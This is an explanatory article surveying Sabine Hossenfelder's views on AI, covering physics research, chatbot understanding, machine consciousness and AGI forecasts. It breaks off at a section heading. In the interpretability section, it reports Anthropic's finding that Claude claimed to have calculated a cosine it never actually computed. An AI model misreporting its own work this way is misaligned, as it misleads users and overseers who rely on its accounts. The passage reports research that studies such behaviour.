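# Sabine Hossenfelder on artificial intelligence: understanding, AGI, risk and machine consciousness

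## Who is Sabine Hossenfelder, and what does she expect AI to do to physics?

Sabine Hossenfelder is a German theoretical physicist who left academic research to explain science on YouTube, where her channel had 1.79 million subscribers in September 2026. She has regularly covered artificial intelligence (AI) since about 2022, arguing about whether chatbots understand anything, whether a machine could be conscious, how soon AI will match people and how dangerous it is. Chatbots are built on large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans on practically all intellectual tasks.

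### Career

Hossenfelder received her doctorate from Goethe University Frankfurt in 2003, with a thesis on microscopic black holes in theories with extra dimensions of space. She then held postdoctoral posts in Darmstadt, Arizona, Santa Barbara and at the Perimeter Institute in Canada. She became an assistant professor at Nordita, a theoretical physics institute in Stockholm, in 2009, moved to the Frankfurt Institute for Advanced Studies in 2015, and became a visiting researcher at LMU Munich's Center for Mathematical Philosophy in 2023. She said in a video of 17 September 2025 that the Munich affiliation had ended. She has published more than 80 peer-reviewed papers, according to Hunter (2025) in *Sabine Hossenfelder on AI, bad physics, and why science needs reform*, an interview for the website FirstPrinciples.

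She has also written the blog Backreaction since 2006 and published two books for general readers, *Lost in Math* (2018) and *Existential Physics* (2022). The second is about what we can learn from physics about free will, consciousness and the origin of the universe. She began making YouTube videos in earnest during the COVID-19 pandemic, and by late 2024 they had become her main occupation.

### Her quarrel with physics

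Hossenfelder complains that theoretical physicists, especially those working on the foundations, publish papers without making progress. In *Lost in Math* she blamed a preference for beautiful mathematics. She told Hunter that a theorist can invent a particle there is no reason to expect, adjust the parameters until the model more or less works, write it up in the standard format, and almost certainly get it published. She thinks physicists keep doing this because they talk mostly to one another, learn the same techniques and end up thinking about the same things. String theory, which treats particles as tiny vibrating strings, is one of her regular examples. She says its proponents patched the theory whenever an expectation failed, until little was left of the simple idea they had started with. She does sometimes concede a point. In 2024, a few weeks after calling string theory "undead",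 she said that a new paper had strengthened the argument for it.

Other scientists dispute the diagnosis. Replying to her 2022 Guardian column, the cosmologist Phil Bull pointed out that a search that finds no new particle still tests a hypothesis and rules out possibilities. More of the criticism concerns how she presents her case. Jonathan Jarry, a science communicator with a background in biomedical research, made this criticism in *Sabine Hossenfelder Asks If Science Is Dying. It's Not*, published by the McGill Office for Science and Society in April 2025. He thinks she is a gifted teacher but objects to how her claim has grown from video to video, from particle physics to all of physics and then to science as a whole. He has chaired a grant review committee, and he calls it ludicrous to portray publicly funded research as a scam. He also suspects audience capture, because her income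 depends on viewers and her videos about the collapse of science tend to draw more of them than her videos explaining science.

Jarry's counterexamples include the Higgs boson, gravitational waves, the first image of a black hole and nearly 6,000 planets around other stars. They are good evidence against the claim that science is failing. They are weaker evidence against Hossenfelder's narrower complaint, which is about what theorists working on the foundations of physics do now, because theorists predicted the Higgs boson in the 1960s and gravitational waves in 1916.

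In September 2025 the journalist Dan Kagan-Kans went further than Jarry, placing her in a Wall Street Journal essay among the YouTubers of "conspiracy physics", who portray the academic field as a corrupt establishment. Another critic, Dave Farina of the YouTube channel Professor Dave Explains, did not go so far, and began *The Problem With Sabine Hossenfelder* by telling viewers that she was neither a science denier nor a charlatan. Hossenfelder told Hunter in July 2025 that controversy does not bother her and that she is only pointing out things people should be thinking about. That may be an adequate answer to physicists, but Jarry was worried about the rest of her audience, who have no way to tell whether the problems she describes are limited to one subfield or affect the whole science.

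### What she expects of AI

Hossenfelder first wrote at length about AI in research in November 2019, before ChatGPT, in a post on Backreaction titled *What can artificial intelligence do for physics?* She later revised it for the OECD under the same title. The essay covers neural networks that spot the smeared light of distant galaxies, replace slow simulations of galaxy formation, or classify phases of matter that no other method can calculate. She expected a lot from such tools, but wrote that they set no goals of their own and "do not propose models". For a physicist, she argued, they were elaborate ways of fitting and extrapolating data. She thought they were unlikely to bring about the "end of theory" that the journalist Chris Anderson had predicted in 2008.

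By June 2024 she was more hopeful. She had already changed her mind, in March 2023, about whether chatbots understand anything. In *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (Nautilus, 2024), an essay mainly about why she doubted that runaway progress was close, she wrote that AGI would almost certainly unlock huge advances in science. She argued that much knowledge goes to waste because nobody can read the whole scientific literature, and that a machine that could read it all would find insights without new research. It might discover that a drug that failed against one illness should work against another, or that someone in a distant field had already solved a difficult mathematical problem. It might even find correlations in existing data that settle whether dark matter is real.

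In the interview with Hunter a year later, Hossenfelder connected this hope to her criticism of physics. If writing a theory paper is already nearly automatic, LLMs will speed it up, and she expected so many recycled ideas that the original ones would get lost among them. She also thought some good might come of it. Physicists would first have to cross a "valley of despair", but the volume of pointless work would make the underlying problem so obvious that they would finally have to address it.

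She valued the same technology for reading scientific papers. When she gave an LLM a puzzling claim from a decades-old paper, it answered that the claim was wrong and suggested why. She looked it up and found that the model was right. She had also worked on the idea that dark matter behaves as a superfluid, a fluid that flows without friction, and found that very few people knew both of the fields involved. She told Hunter that AI could perhaps make connections between such fields, though she described the models as "not truly creative."

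In February 2026 she returned to the subject in a video, *AI is changing the World Of Theoretical Physics, Fast*. According to Summify's machine-generated summary, she said that theorists may end up interpreting results that machines produce, that a chatbot subscription costs far less than a postdoc, and that a wave of mediocre papers will arrive within one or two years. The summary refers to her as "he", so it is weak evidence for anything beyond the general argument. If it has that much right, she was again discussing Anderson's end of theory, and took it much more seriously than she had in the OECD essay.

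### More papers, and better readers

The flood of papers has begun. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, noted on his blog in September 2026 that the monthly number of preprints in high-energy theory had risen significantly. He attributed the rise to LLMs and had heard of few significant new results among the papers. Woit is a long-standing critic of string theory and so is sympathetic to Hossenfelder's view. But Kagan-Kans, who had written the "conspiracy physics" essay a year earlier, also described an explosion of new papers in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026).

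Her experience with the decades-old paper has become common too. Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Kagan-Kans that he now uses GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to check one of his old papers for mistakes each day, and that it raises points about nearly every one. Woit mentions that Anthropic's Claude found a computational error in the appendix of a well-known paper from the 1980s.

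There is less evidence of the reform she hoped for. Physicists are publicly worrying about how to train students when a machine can do the exercises, but this falls short of journals refusing the papers she considers worthless.

### Fifty unpublished problems

The models' creativity is harder to test, and the most careful measurement of their ability in theoretical physics was not designed to test it. In the spring of 2026 Suvrat Raju, of the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bengaluru, gave a leading model a problem that he had solved but never published. The model failed, but came closer than he expected, and he decided to run a proper experiment. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting benchmark of 50 problems from specialists in fields ranging from fluid flow to quantum gravity. Each problem had to bear on current research and have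 an answer that was easy to check, hard to guess and impossible to look up. A world expert without AI could solve a typical one in about a day or less.

One problem asks for the Page time of a certain kind of black hole, roughly when information starts to come back out of it. A published paper treats a similar case in five spacetime dimensions. The solver has to find that paper, make sense of it, rework the equations for four dimensions and then solve them numerically, although they are ill-behaved at the end points. One of the paper's authors needed about a day to do this. Two of the weaker models used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

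The agents got each question without hints. They could write and run programs, and each attempted the whole set once with web search and once without. The answers were numbers, so marking them took little judgment. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 with web access and 46 without, at an average cost of less than $3 a problem. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved 46 either way. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, solved about half. The models did nearly as well without the web, which suggests they have memorised much of the physics literature, as Hossenfelder wanted a librarian to do.

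In September 2026, according to Kagan-Kans, Raju reported preliminary results in which the leading models solved about 60% of the problems. Once the problem set was complete, Astra scored nearly 90%. The team then showed Astra the human solutions to the problems it had apparently missed and asked where it had gone wrong. Its replies identified subtle errors in the human solutions, including one that Karch had written. After the experts checked and corrected their answers, Astra's score rose to 49 of 50.

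Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems, in which a known technique extends a known result, and do not present solving them as originality. Many contributors made their problems by changing the parameters of a calculation in a recent paper, and Chandra and colleagues add that researchers sometimes write incremental papers in the same way. Hossenfelder complains of very nearly this kind of routine paper production, and each calculation now costs under $3, so the benchmark supports her forecast of a flood better than it tests her remark about creativity. It does count against another thing she told Hunter, that GPT would serve people who wanted more nonsense while real progress was harder to get, because right answers to questions on which specialists made mistakes are not nonsense.

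In the one problem that no model solved, the agents had to find an equation that would produce a given curve. Chandra and colleagues kept it because it resembles what a researcher does with slightly imprecise data, working out the physics behind them and bending some rules along the way. That is closer to making a theory than anything else in the set. But it is a single problem, it depends partly on a play on words, and Kagan-Kans calls it something of a trick question.

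Chandra and colleagues could not measure how well AI agents handle the earlier stages of research, where a physicist decides what to ask, and offer only their impressions. They think current agents are poor at dropping a problem that proves too hard and finding an easier one that is equally interesting. When asked to propose new problems, the agents dwell on details that a human might find dull. The team accepts that other physicists may have had different experiences.

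### Who did what in Craig's proof

Hossenfelder made her remark in July 2025, when AI models were much weaker. That spring, the Harvard physicist Andrew Strominger and two colleagues asked ChatGPT to help simplify an extremely complicated formula for how certain gluons, the particles that carry the strong force, interact. "It just fumbled," Strominger told the Harvard Gazette (2026), adding that the latest model was "a whole new ballgame".

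By September 2026 Claude could carry out one of the largest calculations in that field. Matt von Hippel, who used to work in it, had publicly challenged AI companies to produce a result of this size. People at Anthropic gave Claude a one-sentence statement of the problem and told it to keep going. The work cost one or two thousand dollars, and the physicist Lance Dixon validated the answer. As far as Woit could tell, Claude had used known methods throughout.

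The chiral fermion preprint of October 2026 is a more interesting case, because the method had to be new. It concerns the Standard Model, the theory of the known particles and three of the four forces. Physicists calculate with it very successfully but have lacked a complete definition of it. The natural way to get one is to replace continuous spacetime with a grid of points, as they already do for the strong force. This is difficult for the weak force, because it acts differently on left-handed and right-handed particles. Matter particles of that sort, called chiral fermions, acquire spurious copies on a grid.

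A technique from the 1990s removes the copies but leaves an angle, or phase, undetermined in the sum over fermion states for each configuration of the force fields. The phase must be chosen for all configurations at once, so that it varies smoothly and the physics does not depend on arbitrary conventions of description, a requirement known as gauge invariance. In 1998, Martin Lüscher showed how to do this for the simplest kind of force, which includes electromagnetism. The problem stayed open for the more complicated forces of the Standard Model until Craig (2026) solved it in *A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions* by comparing the fermions on a series of increasingly fine grids.

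Nathaniel Craig is a particle theorist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, who was spending a year at OpenAI. He chose the problem, which lay outside his usual field, and proposed extending Lüscher's result by refining the grid. Craig, Astra and outside experts revised the plan several times, and Craig singles out Maarten Golterman and Yigal Shamir among those experts. He describes the resulting proof as "Astra-led". He then rewrote much of Astra's text and added sections of his own. He and his colleagues also proposed tests of the result, which Astra carried out. For one of them, Astra wrote a version of the mathematics in the proof-checking language Lean, which accepted it.

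Edward Witten, probably the most eminent living theorist, wrote a follow-up within weeks. Witten (2026), in *A Note On Lattice Definition of Gauge Theories With Chiral Fermions*, credits Craig with "several new ideas" and describes a different method, which another physicist, Hsu, had found independently. This method keeps the force fields on the grid, fills them in smoothly between the points, and leaves the fermions in continuous space, where the copies never arise. Craig had written that more elegant solutions undoubtedly existed. Neither he nor Witten offers a practical way to simulate the weak force, and Craig says that defining the full theory in continuous spacetime is still an open problem.

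Woit was less impressed. He called the work a modest advance on Lüscher, along a line of research that physicists had largely abandoned for good reason, and he thought the deeper insight the problem needs was far beyond current models. Hossenfelder said much the same in 2025, but her remark now looks too sweeping. Craig does not specify in his acknowledgments which new ideas were his and which were Astra's, but Astra probably supplied some of them, since it led a proof that specialists had failed to find for a quarter of a century. In mathematics, Chandra and colleagues note, AI agents have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hossenfelder had tried AI agents on it herself. Chandra and colleagues knew of no comparable breakthrough in theoretical physics by an agent working alone, and in Craig's case a physicist chose the question and the approach.

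## Does she think chatbots understand anything, and could a machine be conscious?

Hossenfelder used to think that AI systems understood nothing. In *10 differences between artificial intelligence and human intelligence* (2019), a post on Backreaction, she wrote that neural networks "do not build models of the world" and only learn to classify patterns. Noise too faint for a person to see could make a network mistake a turtle for a rifle. On 11 March 2023, a few months after the launch of ChatGPT, she published a video titled *I believe chatbots understand part of what they say. Let me explain.* She wrote in its description that she had thought of today's AIs as "actually pretty dumb" but had recently changed her mind, and now believed that they understood some of what they did, "if not very much".

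### From the Chinese Room to quantum mechanics

Two machine-generated summaries of the video, TwinMind's and Summify's, agree on the main steps of her argument. She began with the Chinese Room, a thought experiment the philosopher John Searle published in 1980 to show that running a program is not enough for understanding. Searle imagines himself in a locked room with a program that can answer questions in Chinese, a language he does not know. People outside pass him questions in English and Chinese. He answers the English ones himself and the Chinese ones by carrying out the program by hand. His answers in both languages look equally good from outside, but he understands only the English. Peter Taylor described the set-up this way in a reader comment on Language Log's *Searle's "Chinese room" and the enigma of understanding*, correcting the account the post had taken from Wikipedia.

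Hossenfelder mentioned two common objections. One is that the whole room, man and rulebook together, understands Chinese even if the man does not. The other is that the man lacks contact with the physical things the words refer to. She thought both missed the point, and compared the room to physics instead. Physicists have a rulebook for quantum mechanics, consisting of equations and instructions for using them. Often they don't even apply the rules themselves, because a computer does the calculation. If using the equations successfully counts as understanding quantum mechanics, then using language successfully should count as some understanding of what the language is about.

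The science writer John Horgan had drawn a similar comparison in Scientific American and found it disturbing, because it suggests that physicists may be following rules without understanding them. The analogy supports that conclusion equally well, so Hossenfelder needed a separate account of what understanding is.

### A model that can answer questions

Hossenfelder says that understanding something means having a useful internal model of it that captures its properties well enough to answer questions about it. A person who understands cows can tell you that they have four legs, give milk and stand around in meadows, without looking at one. In mathematical terms, she called this relation an isomorphism, meaning a one-to-one map between the model and the real thing. Strictly, the map covers only the properties that the model includes, so understanding can be partial. By this definition, physicists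 understand quantum mechanics, because they have applied its equations so often that they have a model of it in their heads. Their difficulty is that the equations do not translate into everyday words.

She used school arithmetic to distinguish a model from a lookup table. A child who has memorised the multiplication tables can answer any question on them, so a teacher tests understanding by asking for a product that is not in the tables. A lookup table fails this test, whereas a neural network extracts patterns from its examples and applies them to new cases. In 2019 she had treated pattern recognition as a poor substitute for a model of the world, but she now thought that finding a pattern and extending it was what people mean by understanding.

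But input and output alone cannot show whether a system has a model, because a long enough lookup table would also contain the teacher's new question. The philosopher Ned Block described such a machine in 1981, with a stored reply for every sensible conversation of a given length. Hossenfelder answered that we know neural networks are not lookup tables, since people programmed and trained them, so a model of the subject must be somewhere in their weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets. According to TwinMind, this made her more confident that neural networks understand things than she was that the average first-grader does.

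She was right that a chatbot able to handle arbitrary new questions has to compute its answers rather than look them up in a table. A table of all 20-word strings from a vocabulary of 50,000 would have about 10<sup>94</sup> entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But the chatbot might compute its answers from many shallow associations between words that usually give the right result, rather than from a model of the subject. Her 2023 argument included no examination of a network's internals to check.

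### Is Toronto north of London?

Her main example of a gap in ChatGPT's understanding was its answer when she asked whether Windsor, just west of London, or Toronto was further north. ChatGPT correctly gave Windsor's latitude as 51.5°N and Toronto's as 43.7°N, but concluded that Toronto was further north. Hossenfelder said it made this mistake because it knew how words relate to one another but had no three-dimensional model of the Earth. She similarly attributed the extra arms in AI-generated pictures to image generators having learned from flat images. She argued that people invented language to exchange information about their internal models, and that a system that learns only from text misses much of what those models contain.

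Her diagnosis of the Toronto mistake is doubtful. Anyone who has the two latitudes can answer by comparing them, without a globe. AlexDeM, a user of OpenAI's community forum, tried the question on the day of the video, with London in place of Windsor. ChatGPT first answered Toronto. When asked to explain, it wrote that a higher latitude means further north and correctly chose London. When AlexDeM pointed out the contradiction, it apologised and went back to Toronto, and it took two more corrections to return it to London. ChatGPT had the latitudes and the rule but could not reliably apply the rule to them.

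Text can also teach a model more geography than she allowed. Later in 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark read the approximate latitude and longitude of places from the internal activity of Llama 2, a language model trained on text. Llama 2 therefore had something close to the internal model Hossenfelder had in mind, though a system that has one may still fail to use it when answering a question.

### Would this have persuaded Searle?

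Searle would probably not have been persuaded, because his argument applies to every program, not only to lookup tables. In his 1980 paper he already considered a program that simulates the neurons of a Chinese speaker. He replied that a man could carry it out by opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes and would still understand no Chinese. Given a chatbot's weights on paper and an enormous amount of time, Searle could do its multiplications by hand too. In response to the claim that language models understand words because they place them on a numerical map of meanings, Mind Matters (2024), a website of the Discovery Institute, argues that the machine is still following rules, however sophisticated the lookup becomes.

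The computer scientist John McCarthy, whom Language Log quotes, had a better answer to Searle. He thought Searle had confused the man with the program he is running. Any understanding of Chinese would belong to the program, so the man's ignorance is no evidence against it. Hossenfelder had set aside a similar objection about the whole room, but she needs something like it because the internal model she describes is in the system, not in the man.

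Her definition replaces Searle's question of whether the symbols mean anything to the system that handles them with the question of whether the system contains a working model. A weather simulation has a good model of a storm and can answer questions about tomorrow, yet few people would say that it understands the weather. Hossenfelder could accept that it understands the weather a little. Her question has the advantage that researchers can investigate it by examining the network. It leaves out what understanding feels like, which she discussed separately as part of the problem of consciousness.

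### Nothing in the brain but particles

According to TwinMind, she said at the end of the 2023 video there is nothing magic about the human brain. Her reasoning was that the brain consists of connections that process information, so if people can be conscious, computers can be too, and she expected that they eventually would be. This follows from her reductionism. In a Backreaction post of April 2020, she called the history of science "a success story of reductionism", in which biology reduces to chemistry, chemistry to atoms and atoms to elementary particles.

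Unlike panpsychists, she does not conclude that the particles themselves are conscious. In a Backreaction post of January 2019, she argued that an electron with thoughts would need internal states that could change, and that physicists would have noticed these in particle collisions long ago. In *Existential Physics* she lists panpsychism among the questions that science cannot answer. The philosopher Jenann Ismael, reviewing the book for the Times Literary Supplement, wanted her to state her criterion more clearly. Ismael pointed out that scientists would have to give up electrons as well if they could believe only in things that they can see with the naked eye or that no other explanation could replace. A conscious machine would pose just as great a difficulty, since nobody can observe its experience directly.

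Hossenfelder thinks consciousness is a real property of sufficiently complex physical systems. Mind Matters (2020) complained that she underestimates the problem of consciousness, and argued that a conscious universe makes more sense than the idea that one's own consciousness is an illusion. However, she does not call consciousness an illusion.

A more serious problem is that "a computer could be conscious" does not follow from "the brain is made of particles". Searle accepted that the brain is a physical machine and denied only that running a program is enough to produce a mind. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, argues in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. Living cells are also made of particles, so physics alone does not decide between Seth and Hossenfelder. She must also assume that consciousness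 depends on the pattern of information processing and not on the material. Her 2019 post gave a reason to doubt this. One of the ten differences she listed was that in the brain "form and function go together", while an artificial neuron is only a number in a computer.

### Monitoring oneself

Hossenfelder set out her criteria in the video *How could we tell whether AI has become conscious?*, which probably dates from 2024. She cited Robert Lawrence Kuhn's 2024 review of more than 200 theories of consciousness, and predicted that chatbots would start reworking their text before showing it, as OpenAI's first reasoning model did from that September. According to TwinMind's summary, she assumed that consciousness emerges in large collections of suitably connected, interacting particles. She also thought a conscious system must monitor its own activity as a whole and have a model that predicts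 what it observes, so it needs a predictive model of itself.

One way to look for such a model is the mirror test. Researchers mark an animal somewhere it cannot see and watch whether it examines its own body when it sees its reflection. Elephants and some primates and birds pass, and she credited them with some consciousness. She admitted that behaviour may not reflect what goes on inside, but argued that evolution has closely linked the two in animals. This argument does not extend to chatbots, because they learned how a conscious being talks from human writing.

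She treated consciousness as a matter of degree, depending on how well a system monitors itself and how accurately it predicts. In her view, rocks have almost none. She thought ChatGPT was not conscious, because it had no self-monitoring (external code did the monitoring and scheduling) and only limited powers of prediction. In a survey she mentioned, more than two thirds of participants thought ChatGPT had at least some consciousness, while 16% of those who answered her Twitter poll thought it was conscious. She rated Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot Atlas higher. It needs a model of its body and surroundings to stay upright, and has to correct both as it moves, so she thought it had some awareness of itself. However, she wrote in the video's description that "robots necessarily have a limited amount of consciousness."

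Her verdict on Atlas does not follow from her criteria. In the same description she called them the "minimal necessary ingredients" of consciousness. A system that lacks one cannot be conscious, which is enough to rule out ChatGPT if she was right about how it works, but Atlas could have them all and still not be conscious. It is also doubtful that Atlas meets the self-monitoring requirement, since keeping track of its limbs and balance is not the same as tracking the activity of its own control system.

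Hossenfelder expected the next chatbots to remember conversations, rework their text before showing it, and keep track of how users react. She thought these abilities would make them more self-aware. Many chatbots now have memories, and reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, so by her standards they should have moved some way towards consciousness since 2024. She also thought conscious AI might need legal protection, and that owning it or selling its services would raise the question of slavery. She said this gives AI companies a reason to prevent their systems from becoming conscious, but she doubted they would succeed.

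She applied the same sliding scale to free will in 2025, when she spoke to the physicist Brian Keating for Into the Impossible's *AI Has Free Will?* She thinks the laws of physics determine what people and machines do, apart from a random element, but that we can still ask how much of a system's behaviour comes from its own deliberation. She placed AI somewhere between a phone and a person on this measure, with "a very, very low level of free will". She did not think current AI had emotions, but she thought something like happiness might develop in it, because happiness evolved in people as a reward for useful behaviour and AI systems already learn from rewards.

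### How Claude adds 36 and 59

On 8 April 2025 she published a video titled *New Research Reveals How AI "Thinks" (It Doesn't)*, about new evidence from inside a language model. Anthropic's researchers had traced some of the computations of their model Claude 3.5 Haiku and described the results in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). They found that when the model added 36 and 59, it ran two computations in parallel, one giving the rough size of the sum and the other its exact last digit, and combined them to get 95, rather than simply using memorised addition tables. When they asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1.

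Hossenfelder concluded, in the video's description, that current AI cannot understand its own "thought processes" and is therefore "not near anything you could call conscious". This fits the criteria of her 2024 video, since a system that is wrong about its own workings is monitoring itself badly. But conscious people are often wrong about their own workings too. In a 1977 study, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson laid out four identical pairs of stockings and asked shoppers to choose the best. The shoppers tended to pick the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as the reason. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from what people had written about it, but learned its own method for doing the sums.

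Another of Anthropic's findings supports her better. When the researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have calculated the answer, but they found no trace of the calculation, which apparently never took place.

But the study is poor evidence that AI does not think. Anthropic's researchers expected Claude to write verse word by word and look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. They gave it a line ending in "grab it" and found that it had picked "rabbit" as the rhyme before starting the next line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" concept, Claude ended the line with "habit" instead. When they inserted "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green". They also asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Claude internally represented Texas before answering Austin, and when the researchers replaced that representation with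 California's, it answered Sacramento.

Experiments like these provide evidence about a model's inner workings that her 2023 argument lacked. The addition experiment is almost the same as her own schoolroom test, and Claude passed because it used a method rather than a memorized table. Anthropic cautions that its tools capture only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and may introduce distortions. But when changing an intermediate step changes the answer to match, that is good evidence that the model uses that step.

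The two videos do not strictly contradict each other. Claude can have a working model of addition without having one of itself, and in 2023 Hossenfelder claimed only the former. But if understanding is having a usable internal model, a system that plans a rhyme and builds a line towards it is doing something that deserves to be called thinking. The "It Doesn't" in the later video's title makes sense only if thinking requires self-knowledge, which her 2023 definition of understanding did not require.

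### Can a model report what is going on inside it?

Six months later Anthropic tested self-knowledge more directly. Jack Lindsey inserted the pattern of activity for a particular concept into Claude and asked whether it detected an injected thought. Sometimes it did, and named the concept correctly. Transformer's *Claude can identify its 'intrusive thoughts'* reports that the detection itself interested Lindsey most. Claude detected the intrusion before the concept had appeared in its answer, so it could not have inferred this from its own words. The best model succeeded in only about a fifth of the trials, and Anthropic did not claim that it was conscious. Still, Hossenfelder's general statement that AI cannot understand its own processes now looks too strong.

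In July 2026 Anthropic described what it calls J-space, a part of Claude's internal activity in which the model can reason silently about things unrelated to the text it is writing. The research paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (title from Paul, Weiss' *Finding a Precondition for Consciousness?*), uses the word "conscious" more than 200 times without describing Claude as conscious, according to Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026). In global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. Hossenfelder had compared her own requirement for consciousness, self-monitoring, to ideas of this kind. A workspace whose contents the model can report is less than a monitor of the whole system. But it is inside the network, whereas in 2024 she had denied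 that ChatGPT was conscious because its monitoring took place outside the network.

Hossenfelder became more concerned about machine consciousness during 2025. In April she said that AI could not understand its own thoughts. In July she made *These People Believe They Made AI Sentient*, about users who believe their chatbots are sentient, and judged that they were not just trolling. In a blog post of 29 November, *I Worry AI Might Become Conscious*, she wrote that few people seemed interested in "how AI is learning to think about itself". She was still convinced that AI would eventually become conscious, and now worried that nobody would notice, "because no one is watching out for it."

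Quite a few people are studying these questions. Johnston (2026), in *Consciousness, Understanding & Mechanistic Interpretability*, collects half a dozen lines of research, most from within three months of her post. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel is more pessimistic about what such research can achieve. He argues in *AI and Consciousness* (2026) that people will have built thousands or millions of machines whose consciousness is open to dispute before anyone knows how to settle the matter.

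## Does she think human-level AI is near?

Hossenfelder expects AI to outsmart people soon, but she does not expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI would improve AI and bring extremely rapid progress in technology and society. She argued this in a June 2024 Nautilus essay and also asked whether such an explosion is near in a video listed in TwinMind's *Is the Intelligence-Explosion Near?* In 2025 she added that large language models would not reach human level.

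### What Aschenbrenner forecast

The essay replies to *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher in his mid-20s. OpenAI had recently fired him, and he had since founded an investment firm focused on AGI. According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a scorecard of his predictions, he estimated that the computing power used to train leading models grows about 3.2-fold a year and that better algorithms multiply that gain by about the same factor, for a combined tenfold gain each year. He expected further gains from what he calls "unhobbling", or removing avoidable handicaps such as a lack of memory. By 2027 he expected models to have about 100,000 times the effective computing power of GPT-4 and to exceed people on nearly all tasks.

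Hossenfelder accepted much of this. She thought the handicaps would soon disappear, and expected another big advance from symbolic reasoning, which applies the rules of logic to explicit statements. She was confident that AI would overtake people because, she wrote, the human brain is slow and makes constant mistakes, so a machine that only thought faster and avoided faulty conclusions would have a dramatic effect. She also agreed that AI would soon afterwards do research on itself and improve its own algorithms. But she thought Aschenbrenner had underestimated how far energy and data would limit what followed.

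### Ten power plants by 2028

Aschenbrenner expected the most advanced models to need 10 gigawatts of power by 2028, at a cost of several hundred billion dollars, and 100 gigawatts by 2030, at a cost of a trillion. Hossenfelder pointed out that a typical power plant delivers about 1 gigawatt, so someone would have to build ten of them by 2028 as well as the computer. Aschenbrenner proposed burning natural gas, and thought that about 1,200 new wells would supply even the 100-gigawatt cluster. She replied that anyone who thought such a cluster and a robot workforce could be built within six years had lost touch with the real world.

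So far the builders have nearly kept to Aschenbrenner's schedule, which had the largest cluster reaching about 1 gigawatt in 2026. The research group Epoch AI put the largest operating data center, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, at 946 megawatts in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026). The largest site would have to grow about 2.8-fold a year to reach 10 gigawatts by the end of 2028, and about threefold a year to reach 100 gigawatts by the end of 2030. The first Colossus opened in July 2024 with roughly 150 megawatts, so growth since then has been about 2.3-fold a year. At that rate the largest site would reach 10 gigawatts in mid-2029 and 100 gigawatts in early 2032. This comparison slightly favors Aschenbrenner, because he forecast the power of a single training cluster, and a data center's owner may use part of it for other work.

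The companies can afford the 10-gigawatt step. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend up to about $740 billion between them in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026). *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* notes that Meta has ordered ten gas plants for a single project in Louisiana, the number Hossenfelder had found implausible.

The 100-gigawatt step is much harder. It would take about a fifth of average US electricity use. Hossenfelder argued that nobody can raise the output of an advanced product without raising the output of all its components. The wait for large gas turbines, for example, has reached six years, and manufacturers have sold their production through 2027. Chips are another constraint. Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the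 AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Newer chips also do more work per watt, so the power they need is growing even more slowly. A site that grew threefold a year would therefore need a growing share of the world's AI chips. Her doubts about 2030 still look reasonable, but 10 gigawatts by 2028 or soon after no longer looks far-fetched.

Her energy argument has a gap, however. She accepted that AI would improve its own algorithms, and better algorithms do more with the same electricity. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. A shortage of power plants would slow progress, but by much less than one would expect from counting gigawatts alone.

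### Data that nobody has written down

She argued that language models had already absorbed much of the data online. New text appears every day, but most of it only keeps a model up to date. To get better, AI would need both tacit knowledge, the know-how that people carry in their heads, and information about properties of physical objects that nobody can extract from video. She wrote that faster learning would not help because "a computer can't learn from what isn't there."

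Developers have since got around part of the problem by letting models produce their own training material in subjects where a computer can check the answer. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had trained to reason this way. The model learned from its own repeated attempts at problems, with a reward when its final answer was right and no worked solutions by people. Its success rate on problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

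This works best in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. A model does not learn how hard to grip an egg this way, so Hossenfelder's argument still applies to much of what people know about the physical world.

### Robots that build robot factories

Aschenbrenner proposed sending out robots to collect the missing data. He expected AI to solve the remaining problems of robotics, and the first robots to build factories that made more robots, until self-replicating factories covered the Nevada desert. Hossenfelder asked what the robots would build the factories with. Presumably other robots would have to mine and transport the materials, and those robots would come from factories made of the same materials. Much of the work would also need plans, permits and people, all of which take time. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, spent $20 million and several years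 just planning its next collider. She thought the robot revolution would take "decades at best."

The circularity is not a serious objection. Steel mills are made of steel, but people built the first ones with what they had, and human-run factories can build the first robots in the same way. *The Coming Intelligence Explosion*, an essay on the opposite side of the debate, treats the circle as the source of growth, since each generation of robot factories could build more and better ones. The disagreement is about how long each round would take, and on that question her point about permits and supply chains is strong.

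Robots have improved since 2024, but they are nowhere near running a supply chain. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) describes a humanoid that picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. That was a proof of concept for one kind of task, in a factory that people had built and supplied.

### Simon, Minsky and Vinge

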